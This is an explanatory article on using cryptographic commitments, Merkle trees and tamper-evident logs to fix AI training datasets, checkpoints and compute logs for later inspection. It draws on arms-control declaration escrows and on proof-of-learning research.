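# Cryptographic commitments to AI training datasets, checkpoints and compute logs

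## How a commitment fixes a record without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment is a short string of bits that fixes the content of a secret record. Its maker publishes the string and keeps the record private. Nobody can work out the record from the string, but when the maker later reveals the record, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Cryptographers formalised the idea in the 1980s, and engineers have since built it into services that date documents and into public logs of website certificates. In the past few years, researchers have proposed using it for the training of AI models.

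Suppose a company trains a large model in 2026, and in 2036 a court or regulator wants to know whether the training set contained a certain hospital's records, or whether the run used more chips than a treaty allowed. The company may still have the files, but they prove little, since it could have rewritten them at any time in those ten years. Showing them to somebody in 2026 would settle the matter, but it would also reveal data and weights that companies guard as trade secrets and states guard as military secrets. A commitment avoids both problems. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe the basic arrangement, in which a provider publicly commits to its training dataset without revealing it, and later opens the commitment for a regulator.

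The developer, which papers also call the "prover" or "trainer", makes the commitment and may be a company or a state. The inspector, called the "verifier" or "auditor" in many papers, later checks the opened record.

### The parts of a training run

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step using batches of data. A training run produces several kinds of records, and a developer could commit to any of them.

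- The data: every text, image or other example that the run used, in the order in which the run used it.
- The code and settings: the training program, the versions of the software libraries under it, and choices such as the batch size, the learning rate and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for every shuffle and random draw in the run.
- The checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at one moment in training. Developers save them anyway, so that a hardware failure does not cost them the whole run.
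- The optimizer values. The optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch into changes of the weights. Common optimizers keep running averages for every single weight, and a run that resumes without those averages takes a different course.
- The compute logs, which record what work ran on which chips and when. They bear less on the content of the model than on the size of the run, and on what else the same chips were doing.

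The training state is everything a developer needs to resume training exactly: weights, optimizer values, position in the data and random seeds. The training transcript is the record of the whole run, with its data in order, code, settings and checkpoints. An inspector who holds a transcript can attempt a replay, which means rerunning part of the training from a checkpoint to check whether it produces the recorded result.

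### Hashes, salts and the two steps of a commitment

Commitments of this kind use hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint called a hash. Merkle (1979), in *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems*, requires such a function to accept input of any size, produce output of a fixed size, and be easy to compute. Nobody should feasibly be able to recover the input from the output, or to find a second input with the same output as a given one. Merkle's example output was 100 bits long. SHA-256, a common choice today, produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of weights.

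Merkle's last condition stops an outsider from swapping a forged file for a genuine one, but it does not fully protect against a dishonest developer, who chooses both files. Before publishing anything, such a developer could prepare many versions of a true record and a presentable one, and search for a pair with the same hash. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, therefore asked for a stronger property, that nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same hash, called a collision. If the hash has n bits, finding a match for one given file takes about 2^n attempts. Finding any colliding pair takes only about 2^(n/2), because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried. At Merkle's 100 bits that is 2^50 attempts, which a determined company could carry out. At 256 bits it is 2^128, which is not feasible for anyone unless the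 hash function has a flaw, as some older ones did.

A commitment scheme wraps the hash in two steps. The version in Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026), in *PrivaDE*, a protocol for pricing a dataset before its sale, is typical. The commit step takes a secret message and produces a public value together with a random value, which stays secret. The open step takes the public value, the message and the random value, and accepts or rejects. With a hash function H the scheme comes to this:

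- Commit: choose a random string s, compute C = H(s, record), publish C, and keep s and the record.
- Open: give the inspector s and the record. The inspector computes H(s, record) and compares the result with C.

The scheme must be binding, meaning that the developer cannot open the commitment to a different record, and hiding, meaning that the commitment reveals nothing about the record. Binding follows from the difficulty of finding collisions, while hiding depends on the random string s, called the salt.

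A commitment needs a salt because a hash, though it looks random, lets anyone who can guess the record confirm the guess. Suppose a one-line record in a compute log gives the number of chips in a run. Anyone who knows the format of the line can hash it with every number from one to a million, in about a second on an ordinary laptop, and see which hash matches the published one. Large records have the same weakness if other people hold copies. A rival could hash a well-known public text collection and learn whether a developer trained on exactly that collection. With a salt of 256 secret random bits in front of the record, the rival would have to guess those bits too. The salt needs a fixed length, or the developer could later claim that the first few bytes of the record belonged to the salt. The developer also has to keep the salt as long as the record, because even an honest developer cannot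 open the commitment without it.

Collision resistance does not guarantee hiding, even with a salt. The usual argument for hiding assumes that the hash function's output behaves as if it were random, which cryptographers accept for the standard functions. A developer can also use a commitment without opening it. Balan and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an inspector that a committed record has some property without revealing the record. In June 2025 they knew of no working system that linked such proofs all the way from raw data through training to a model's answers.

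### A tree over four pieces

When a single hash covers a whole dataset, an inspector can't check one document against it without receiving all the others, because computing the hash requires every document. Merkle addressed this problem with a tree of hashes.

Take four pieces of data, P1 to P4, with a separate salt for each, s1 to s4. The developer first hashes each piece with its salt, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the pair of results:

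```
a = H(0, s1, P1)      b = H(0, s2, P2)
c = H(0, s3, P3)      d = H(0, s4, P4)

e = H(1, a, b)        f = H(1, c, d)

root = H(1, e, f)
```

The developer publishes the 32-byte root, which commits to all four pieces. If the inspector asks for P3, the developer hands over P3, its salt s3, and the hashes d and e, which form the inclusion proof. The inspector computes c from P3 and s3, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares it with the published one. To pass off a different third piece, the developer would need one whose path ends in the same root, which would require a hash collision. Because every step distinguishes its left input from its right, the proof also shows that P3 is the third piece.

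P1, P2 and P4 stay secret throughout. The inspector does receive d, a hash of P4, so each piece needs its own salt. Without one, the inspector could guess at P4's content and check each guess against d.

The 0 or 1 at the front of each input keeps the hashes of data separate from the hashes of hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, prescribes such markers. Without them, a developer could present the string made of a and b as a piece of data and "prove" that it was in the tree, because its hash is e, which is in the tree.

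The tree is most useful for large files. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each fills a checkpoint of one terabyte. Cutting the checkpoint into one-megabyte pieces and hashing each piece gives a million hashes, called leaves, in the bottom row of the tree. Each level halves the count, and since 2^20 is 1,048,576, about 20 levels lead from a leaf to the root. The inclusion proof needs one hash per level: 20 times 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. An inspector who receives one megabyte of weights and this proof can compute 21 hashes to confirm that the megabyte sat in that place in the committed checkpoint. A dataset a thousand times larger would add only ten hashes to the proof. The developer has more work to do. It must read and hash the whole terabyte once, then either store the tree's roughly two million hashes (64 megabytes) or recompute them on demand.

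### Records that grow: chains and append-only logs

A tree fixes a finished collection, but the records of a training run keep growing for weeks or months. The developer therefore also needs a way to commit to records as the run produces them, so that it can't revise them later.

Merkle designed his tree for digital signatures that used each key only once. It let a receiver check any one of a great many keys while storing only the root, which the receiver had "by prior arrangement". Every later use of the tree needs some other way to give an inspector the correct root, because an inspector with the wrong root cannot check anything.

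Haber and Stornetta took as their model the laboratory notebook, whose sewn-in pages and dated entries, unlike a digital file, are hard to alter without leaving traces. They first considered a service that keeps a copy of every document, but rejected it because the service could read the documents, would need enormous storage, might lose or corrupt its copies, and could collude with a client to confirm a false date. If the client instead sends only a hash and the service returns a signed receipt, only the risk of collusion remains.

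"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" introduced linking to stop a time-stamping service from colluding with a client to back-date a document. Each certificate includes a link, which contains the time, client and document hash from the previous request and a hash of the previous certificate's link. The links form a hash chain, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. To back-date a document to last March, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other clients have held since then. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate an entire false chain, long enough to exhaust "the most suspicious challenger".

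A time-stamp in Haber and Stornetta's scheme shows only that nobody back-dated the document, which may be much older than its stamp. The same limit applies to every commitment. They also argued that a company that routinely time-stamps all its documents cannot doctor the incriminating ones later, because the hashes are fixed before it learns which ones are incriminating. This argument fits AI training rather well, since a developer in 2026 cannot know most of what an inspector will ask in 2036. It fails, though, for a developer that is already breaking a rule in 2026 and knows what it has to hide. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) later added trees to the scheme, which reduced the storage and computation needed to keep and check the certificates.

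In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey applied the chain to audit logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. Each new entry carries a hash of the entry and of the chain so far, authenticated with a secret key. After every entry, the machine replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old key. An attacker who seizes the machine finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they cannot forge earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that the attacker controls what the machine writes after the takeover, and that cryptography cannot prevent the deletion of entries, only expose the gap when the machine next reports to a trusted machine.

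Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects entries written during the honest period before an attacker takes over the machine. A developer that keeps its own training logs controls the machine from the first entry, so there may be no honest period to protect. Other people can still detect a rewritten log if they keep copies of the chain's latest hash. Schneier and Kelsey describe a similar safeguard in which several machines record each other's chain values, so that a rewritten log contradicts the other machines' logs.

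Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, addresses the harder case, in which the untrusted party is the sole author of the log. To show that an event belongs to a chain, the log's keeper must produce all the intermediate links. Crosby and Wallach estimated that this would take about 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 kilobytes for their tree-based prototype. Their design uses two kinds of proof. A membership proof, also called an inclusion proof, shows that an event is in the log. An incremental proof shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier one unchanged, which makes the log append-only. Crosby and Wallach stressed that these proofs protect the log only if auditors check them. The keeper can freely change an entry it knows nobody will ever audit, so they assumed frequent audits and at least one auditor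 whom nobody can corrupt.

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified at Google in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). A certificate is a company's statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a certain website, and a false one lets an impostor pose as the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public append-only logs, where site owners can look for any they never ordered.

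The second version of the specification calls the incremental proof a consistency proof. If three more pieces are added to the four-piece tree, the developer hashes them into a subtree with top value g, and the new root is H(1, old root, g). To show that the first four pieces are unchanged, the developer sends only g. The inspector, who kept the old root, combines it with g and gets the new root. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but a proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21, or 672 bytes.

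The keeper of a log can still show different versions to different visitors, each of them consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and treat every log as something its users have to trust. Crosby and Wallach propose that users and auditors compare the roots they have received, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone sees the same one. A developer committing to a training run would need at least to publish the roots this way, with some independent evidence of the date.

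### Checking a sample

Opening every piece of a large record would defeat the purpose of hiding it, and would take the inspector a very long time. Inspectors can draw pieces at random instead. Let p be the share of pieces that are false, in the sense that they would fail the inspector's test on opening. One random opening misses the false pieces with probability 1 - p. All of n independent openings miss them with probability (1 - p)^n. So the chance of catching at least one is

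1 - (1 - p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 300, this comes to about 95%. For small shares, the number of openings needed for 95% confidence is 3 divided by p, which is 30 for a false share of 10% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The formula does not depend on the total number of pieces, so 300 openings give the same confidence for a petabyte as for a terabyte. For the checkpoint above, they amount to 300 megabytes of weights and 192 kilobytes of proofs, or 0.03% of the whole.

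The rule holds only if the developer cannot predict which pieces the inspector will choose, so the inspector must choose them after the developer has published the root. The inspector must also count a refusal to open a piece as a failure. In PrivaDE, for example, the seller of a dataset first commits to each item, and the buyer then repeatedly challenges random items until satisfied.

Sampling is unlikely to catch small, concentrated lies. If only one of a million pieces is false, opening 300 at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it. An inspector who cares about something specific, such as the final checkpoint or the log of one weekend, should ask for it directly.

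### What a commitment does not show

An inclusion proof for an invented compute log verifies just as well as one for a real log. Every design in this tradition has this weakness. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage. Kelsey, in a message that Travis H. answered in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), warned that audit logs of his kind work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) addresses the same problem in a system that tracks warheads with chained commitments. The system draws its data from the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already keep for themselves. Perry and Zhukov argue that neither state would falsify these, because a false inventory risks the loss of a warhead and satellites might expose the falsification. AI developers have a weaker version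 of this incentive. They need accurate checkpoints to recover from failures, but they could keep these for themselves and commit to an edited copy. The inspector therefore needs to test the content, for example with a replay, as well as check the hash.

A root also doesn't show that the record is complete. A developer that trained two models can commit to the records of only one. Unless the rules allow only one commitment per run, it can also commit to several versions of the same run and later open whichever suits it. Certificate Transparency's designers intended to discourage omissions by having browsers refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would make an unlogged certificate of little use to its owner. A model, however, runs equally well whether or not anyone logged its training, and an inspector looking for an unlogged run has to find traces of it outside the tree.

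The record may also be lost. Even public logs with many users are short-lived. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of certificates, would shut down its older logs entirely on February 28, 2026, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists them as logs it formerly ran. Valsorda (2025), in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, built a prototype for saving such logs to the Internet Archive because he did not think Google's copies could last forever. When Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, gave about nine days' notice that another issuer would switch off a group of old logs, Valsorda had to ask for the ones his archive still lacked. Anyone could copy those public logs, but volunteers cannot save a secret training record, and nobody can reconstruct it from its root. If the developer produces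 no file in 2036, the inspector cannot tell from the root whether the developer lost it or destroyed it.

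## Arms-control proposals for committing to secret declarations, 1990 to 2025

Arms-control treaties usually start with a declaration in which each state lists its weapons and often their locations. Inspectors want the list because checking a sample of it takes far less work than counting every weapon. States hesitate to hand it over because an adversary could use it to choose targets. From 1990 on, a few researchers worked on a solution in which a state commits to the whole list at once and opens it entry by entry.

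### Sealed tables for tanks and warheads

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, proposed committing to secret declarations while NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe. In *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, Garwin (1990) expected each side to have about 60,000 items subject to the limits. He ruled out counting them all because that would require a huge inspection force and a halt to all military activity. If the date were known in advance, a full count would also show compliance only on that date. He recalled that during the Vietnam War, limits on US forces in the region applied at the end of each month, and personnel commonly flew out to keep the numbers down.

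In his alternative, every battalion would send the other side an encrypted table of its equipment each day, with one line per item and a separate key for each table or even each line. Inspectors would pick a battalion at random, receive the plain table and its key, and encrypt the table to check that it matched the version they already held. They would then search the battalion's area. If the first 23 items they found all had identification numbers in the table, they could be 90% confident that the battalion's holdings were within 10% of the declared number. The tables for all 60,000 items would total about 6 megabytes a day.

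Garwin compared the encrypted table to a "perfectly secure envelope". He also noticed that a state could mix in standard text and delete every other character of the encrypted table before sending it. The other side could still use the remaining characters to confirm the plain table later, but nobody could recover the table from them, even with the key. This scheme is effectively a commitment, though Garwin didn't call it one. The treaty's signatories instead exchanged their data openly, in printed books that delegates collected at a Vienna palace in November 1990.

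States guard the locations of nuclear warheads much more closely. Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, reported that very few decision makers would consider handing over such data even in encrypted form, because they feared the tables might somehow reveal their secrets. He therefore replaced the encrypted lines with hashes, which are too short to contain the information. The inspecting side is no worse off, since a state could always have refused to supply a decryption key. States could also begin exchanging hashes before they had agreed to reveal anything.

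*Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 US National Academies report on monitoring, explains why an early start matters. States will share detailed inventories only when they trust each other, but much of that trust has to come from sharing inventories. In 1995, for example, Russia declined even to discuss an American draft for a confidential exchange of stockpile totals. While states wait, they lose the chance to confirm how many weapons each is building and dismantling. They could instead exchange commitments to complete declarations immediately and open small random samples over the years, so each state would have to decide at the outset whether to lie.

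The chapter also works out how far a clean sample should reassure an inspector. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 100 of its 500 missiles. Ten random inspections then have a probability P of about 0.9 of finding at least one violation. If the inspector initially gave compliance a probability C, ten clean inspections should raise it to

C / (1 - P(1 - C))

An inspector who started at 90% ends at almost 99%, and one who started at 50% ends at about 90%.

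*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) developed the idea into an "escrow" for whole arsenals. A state would commit to the numbers, types and storage locations of its warheads, and years later it could use those records to prove a particular warhead's history. Inspectors could also check numerical limits without tagging warheads, by asking the state to open the entries for one site and comparing them with what is there.

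### Why short entries need salt

A line about a warhead has few possible contents, so its hash is easy to crack by guessing. The remedy is to add random characters to each line before hashing it. Glaser (2021), in *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, gives an example in which a state declares 16 items and publishes a hash of each. The state then opens the four entries for Site C, which all contain the same text, "SITE C :: W99 :: TIME 12345678", between two strings of random characters. Without the random characters, the four hashes would be identical, so anyone could tell, even before the state opened them, that the entries matched.

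The National Academies' example uses a much longer salt, with 1,024 random bits in each record and a 160-bit hash. Each possible description of a warhead can be combined with 2^1024 salts, but there are only 2^160 possible hashes, so on average about 2^864 salts would turn any given description into the published hash. An inspector with unlimited computing power therefore still could not determine which description is correct. A cheating state could pass off a false description by finding one salt that combines with it to produce the published hash, but this would take about 2^160 attempts.

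### A map of North Korea as a tree

A plain list of hashes shows how many entries it has, unless the state adds dummy entries. The state also can't prove that a place is not on the list without opening every entry. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten; preprint 2018, journal article 2019) addresses both problems by giving every place in the country its own entry.

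The worked example was North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear and missile sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would guide an attack if the talks failed. The scheme lays a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude or longitude (roughly a mile) apart. This gives 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200, points. Each point's two coordinates are written in binary and joined into an 18-digit string. This string gives the path from the root of a Merkle tree to that point's leaf. The leaf contains a commitment either to a description of the site at that point or to the fact that there is none. With 100 to 200 sites to declare, more than 99.8% of the leaves would commit to the absence of a site.

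Empty leaves need salts as much as full ones do. The inclusion proof for one leaf contains 18 other hashes, which together cover the rest of the map. Without salts, all empty regions of the same size would have the same hash, so the inspector could compute that hash in advance and learn from a single opening which of the surrounding regions were empty.

Each site's entry has two layers. The outer message contains a random number from North Korea, another from the inspectors, the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message, which needs its own salt, gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts and composition of uranium and plutonium. North Korea can therefore reveal what a site is for while keeping its inventory secret until shortly before an inspection. The inspectors' random number proves that North Korea made the commitment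 after receiving it and did not reuse an old declaration.

### From the first message to the last opening

North Korean diplomats could bring the root, a string of 256 or 512 bits, to the first meeting on a piece of paper. North Korea could not change its declaration after that, and the United States would not have a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

The two sides would then agree on a freeze. North Korea would stop producing fissile material and weapon components, put its existing weapons into monitored storage, and promise not to move anything between sites. Satellites could help check for movement. The freeze would allow inspectors to compare what they find at a site in the third year with an entry from the first year.

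North Korea would next open the entry for one site, first the outer layer and then the inventory, and invite American inspectors to compare it with what is there. The inspectors could tag the items they counted. Such visits test whether the declaration's entries are correct. Because each opening leaves the other sites hidden, North Korea could open one in return for each American concession. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but note that North Korea might prefer its own order, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. That would weaken the evidence considerably, because a state that had lied about its three most secret sites could first open a hundred others whose entries were true.

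Visits to declared sites can't show that the declaration is complete. To check for omissions, the United States would name the coordinates of a place it suspected, and North Korea would prove whether the escrow included a site there. Inspectors would visit a declared site later. If North Korea had declared nothing there, it would have to allow a special inspection to show that the place was harmless. Because it could not add the site to the escrow later, it would have a reason to declare everything at the start.

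Such a challenge reveals where the Americans are looking, and it may force North Korea to confirm a military site earlier than it planned. A treaty would probably need to limit the number of challenges, or the United States could challenge one location after another until it had covered the whole country.

After the last opening, the United States would have the complete declaration and could have inspected every site in it. It still could not rule out a hidden warhead at a point that North Korea had declared empty and nobody had challenged. Garwin had warned in 2001 that even smaller countries have many places to hide 100 warheads, such as mines, ordinary armouries and the basements of government buildings. The National Academies called clandestine stocks and production the largest challenge for monitoring.

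### Tracking each warhead

The escrow for North Korea covers a single moment, so it stays accurate only under a freeze. In the journal version, but not the 2018 preprint, Philippe and colleagues add that a state could sign a new commitment every period and include the hash of the previous one, which would bind the state to its whole history of declarations.

Perry and Zhukov built a system around such histories. Each warhead has a "passport", a hash chain with a new record for every movement, repair or other event. Each record has eleven fields, including time, location, operation and personnel, and a small Merkle tree over them lets a state open one field at a time. Outsiders can't tell which records belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are, until the state opens the field that links a record to its predecessor.

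The larger change lets the other side check a record without opening it. Every commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. For instance, a rail journey must take a plausible time, and dismantlement must happen at a designated facility. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the limit, the state can't produce the normal proof. It must flag an exception and open the explanation, which the other side can accept or dispute.

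In tests on a rented server, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and under 25 milliseconds to check. At 10,000 events a day, the checking side would store about 22 gigabytes over 30 years. A state could still invent a history that obeys the rules, so the scheme still depends on accurate databases and on inspections.

### Still without a state that uses it

No state appears to have adopted any of these schemes. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, whose team included Perry and Zhukov, demonstrated a prototype of the passport system to the US State Department in 2023. That year Russia suspended New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the two countries stopped exchanging even the data it already required.

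Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, therefore adapted the escrow for a state that acts alone and outlined field experiments to test it. In their example, a state promises to keep 200 of its 300 missile silos empty. It publishes all 300 locations and a list of 200 hashes, one for each empty silo. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a Chilean university's beacon or the EuroMillions lottery, selects entries from the list. A day later, before it could have removed a missile, the state shows commercial satellites that a selected silo is empty.

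A state with only 150 empty silos could cheat by listing 50 of them twice. The two copies would have different hashes because each entry includes its own sequence number. To guard against duplicates, Patton and Podvig have the state open two random entries each time, but the chance of drawing both copies of the same silo is only about 1 in 400. That chance rises over the years if the state keeps the same list, because the opened entries accumulate. The North Korean grid avoids the problem because each place has only one leaf.

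### From missile sites to training runs

An AI developer could use the first step of the escrow almost unchanged. It could hand over a root before anyone had agreed on the terms of inspection, and later reveal the date and size of a training run while keeping its data secret. The National Academies' argument about lost history is stronger here, because a warhead still exists years after its assembly, while a finished run leaves only a model and some records. The size of the records is not an obstacle either, since a terabyte checkpoint needs a tree only about two levels deeper than the map's.

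The grid would suit compute logs. A developer could give every chip a leaf for every hour, including idle hours, so that an inspector could ask about any chip at any hour and the developer could not list one chip twice. A year of logs for 100,000 chips would need 876 million leaves, in a tree of 30 levels. No comparable map exists of all the training runs a developer might have carried out, so the grid can't show that a list of runs is complete.

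Inspection is much harder to transfer to AI. In North Korea, inspectors would compare an entry with weapons still in the building. An inspector visiting a data centre in 2036 is unlikely to find any trace of a 2026 training run beyond the developer's own records, and a freeze would not help because the weights change at every step of training. The nearest equivalent to a site visit is a replay, which tests one part of the developer's record against another. A replay also exposes more than a site visit, because inspectors can count warheads under covers, but a replay needs the actual weights and data, either given to the inspector or run on a machine that both sides trust.

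A training run resembles Perry and Zhukov's passports more than it resembles the map, because each checkpoint follows from the previous one by known rules. But the passport proofs take more than half an hour for a record of eleven short fields, and a large model has billions of weights.

The analogy with arms control is weakest on completeness, meaning whether a declaration leaves anything out. Satellites may notice a secret weapons site, and inspectors can enter it. A secret training run can use declared chips in a declared building, and once it is over, a party requesting a challenge inspection has no secret site to name.

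## Checkpoints as evidence of how a model was trained, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 researchers proposed establishing who had trained a model by rerunning parts of the training between its saved checkpoints. In 2023 other researchers adapted the idea to establish what data a model was trained on, which is the question a regulator would ask.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses disputes over stolen models. If two companies claim the same model, only the one that trained it should have the intermediate weights. The paper also addresses companies that pay outside workers to do part of the training and want to check that the workers did it.

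During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which items went into each batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record so that only the inspector can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a time-stamp. A developer with private data can publish only the hashes of the data and hand over the items themselves when the inspector asks for them, possibly years later. The inspector then works through four steps:

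1. Check the starting weights. If the developer says that they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look like a fresh random draw. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the few largest jumps in each epoch, meaning each full pass through the data.
3. Load the checkpoint before each chosen jump and replay the k steps that follow, using the recorded data and settings.
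4. Accept the segment if the result lies within a set distance, called the tolerance, of the recorded checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest jumps to catch one particular fraud. A thief could train a new model briefly, splice the stolen model onto the end, and train that a little further. Every step in this record would be genuine except the splice. In their experiments an epoch had 390 steps, so an inspector who replayed one random step per epoch would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice. Checking the largest jump in each epoch always found it, because the splice was far larger than any genuine step. A thief who knew how many jumps the inspector would check could hide the splice among other large jumps, so Jia and colleagues suggested adding some random checks.

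The tolerance is necessary because small numerical differences in the chips and their software mean that two runs of the same program on the same data do not produce exactly the same weights. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on two image classifiers, each trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 small images, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. When they replayed the smaller model one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001. When they replayed all 78,000 steps in one go, with the same starting weights and data order, the error was about 0.96. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut this to 0.57, but they slowed training, reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with the larger model.

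An inspector therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint, so that errors cannot build up. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers did anyway, kept the error well below 1. The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. A forger can exploit this tolerance, since any false checkpoint within it passes.

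Jia and colleagues rejected Merkle trees for the weights because of the same numerical differences. The inspector's replayed weights differ slightly from the developer's, so their hashes are completely different. This is a good reason not to compare hashes alone, but a developer can still commit to a checkpoint by its hash and later reveal the full checkpoint, so that the inspector can measure the distance between the two sets of weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses Merkle roots in this way.

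Replaying a small part of a training run can disclose almost the whole dataset to an inspector. Suppose the inspector replays one 12-step segment in each 390-step epoch, or about 3% of the run. Because training reshuffles the data every epoch, the formula that Jia and colleagues give implies that the inspector will see 99.8% of the dataset over 200 epochs. For a language model trained on its data only once, the inspector would see about 3%.

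### A commitment to an invented record

Jia and colleagues conjectured that forgery would take at least as much computation as honest training. Nguyen and colleagues note that later papers showed an adversary could use less computation than honest training requires to produce false transcripts that passed the check.

Hashes and time-stamps cannot fix this, because they bind a developer to an invented transcript as firmly as to a true one. The date is still useful in an ownership dispute, because the thief gets the model only after its owner has trained it and would normally publish later. But a developer that wants to hide its own training data decides when to publish, so it can finish the false record first.

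An inspector can reduce this advantage by requiring commitments during the run. In SciCheck, the developer commits to each epoch's checkpoints when the epoch ends, and a public source of randomness selects the segments for replay only afterwards. The developer then has less time to invent a record and can't know in advance which parts will be replayed. But it could still have prepared a false record before the declared run began.

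By 2023 people wanted to use proof-of-learning for this harder case. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, suggested using proof-of-learning to check that a developer had used only the trust's data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they hold. This scheme required a way to show that a declared transcript had produced those snapshots.

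### Uniqueness and faithfulness

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over its training transcript, and the inspector has to determine whether it is true.

Checking a developer's account of how it trained a model is harder than settling who owns the model. For ownership, proof-of-learning only has to stop forgeries that cost less than training the model, because a thief gains nothing from a more expensive one. A developer that has trained on forbidden data may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the training run, and it has the true checkpoints to work from. Choi and colleagues assumed that such a developer would lie only if it expected to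 get away with it, so the inspector needs a high chance of detecting the lie but not certainty.

A training transcript must meet two requirements. It is unique if the developer cannot find a second dataset that would also lead to the same final weights through a valid run. It is faithful if its checkpoints came from training on the declared data. A transcript can fail the first requirement even if every replay succeeds. In the simplest case, a developer declares that its "random" starting weights happened to be the final weights and that it took no training steps. The record is then consistent and contains no steps to replay.

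The inspector could meet the faithfulness requirement by replaying the whole training run in short segments, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests that needed less computation and could be applied to every segment, and kept replay for the segments that looked wrong.

### A seed made from the dataset

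To make transcripts unique, Choi and colleagues took away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both normally come from a random seed that the developer picks. In their scheme the developer has to compute the seed from the dataset itself:

```
s = H( H(d1) ∘ H(d2) ∘ ... ∘ H(da) ∘ s_rand )
```

Here d1 to da are the items in the dataset, H is a hash function, and the small circle means concatenation. The developer freely picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that they can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the items. The last items in this order stay out of training and serve as a validation set, which the inspector later needs for comparison.

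A developer might train a model on a million documents, one of which it had no right to use. Years later, it might want to declare the same dataset with a harmless document in place of that one.

1. The harmless document has a different hash, so the list of hashes is different and so is s. Changing a single letter would have the same effect.
2. The new s gives new starting weights, with no resemblance to the recorded ones. The inspector computes them from the declared data and finds that they don't match the first checkpoint.
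3. The developer could replace the first checkpoint with the new starting weights. But training from there does not lead to the second checkpoint, so a replay of the first segment fails.
4. The new s also shuffles the documents differently. The declared order now puts most documents in segments where the model did not in fact learn them, and the memorization test can detect this.
5. The developer would therefore need a harmless document that happens to bring back the old starting weights and the old order. If the hash function behaves as if it were random, the only way to find one is to try one document after another, and the number of possible orders of a million documents is far too large for that.

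The rule also prevents the developer from designing documents to steer the training. To push the weights in a chosen direction with a document, the developer has to know what the weights will be when the model reaches it. Those weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the documents, and both depend on the hashes of all the documents, including the new one. If the developer changes the document to suit the weights it expects, the model will reach the document with different weights. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make a document that would push in the desired direction whatever the weights were, but they didn't rule it out.

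A developer could still train honestly on a different dataset, from a properly derived start, and reach the same final weights by luck. Choi and colleagues gave an informal argument that the chance is negligible. Swapping units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with more than 2,500 digits. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of them, so it will almost never lead to the one in the recorded model. The argument requires the arrangements to lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues assumed but did not prove. It fails for the simplest models, which have a single layer and reach nearly the same weights from any start.

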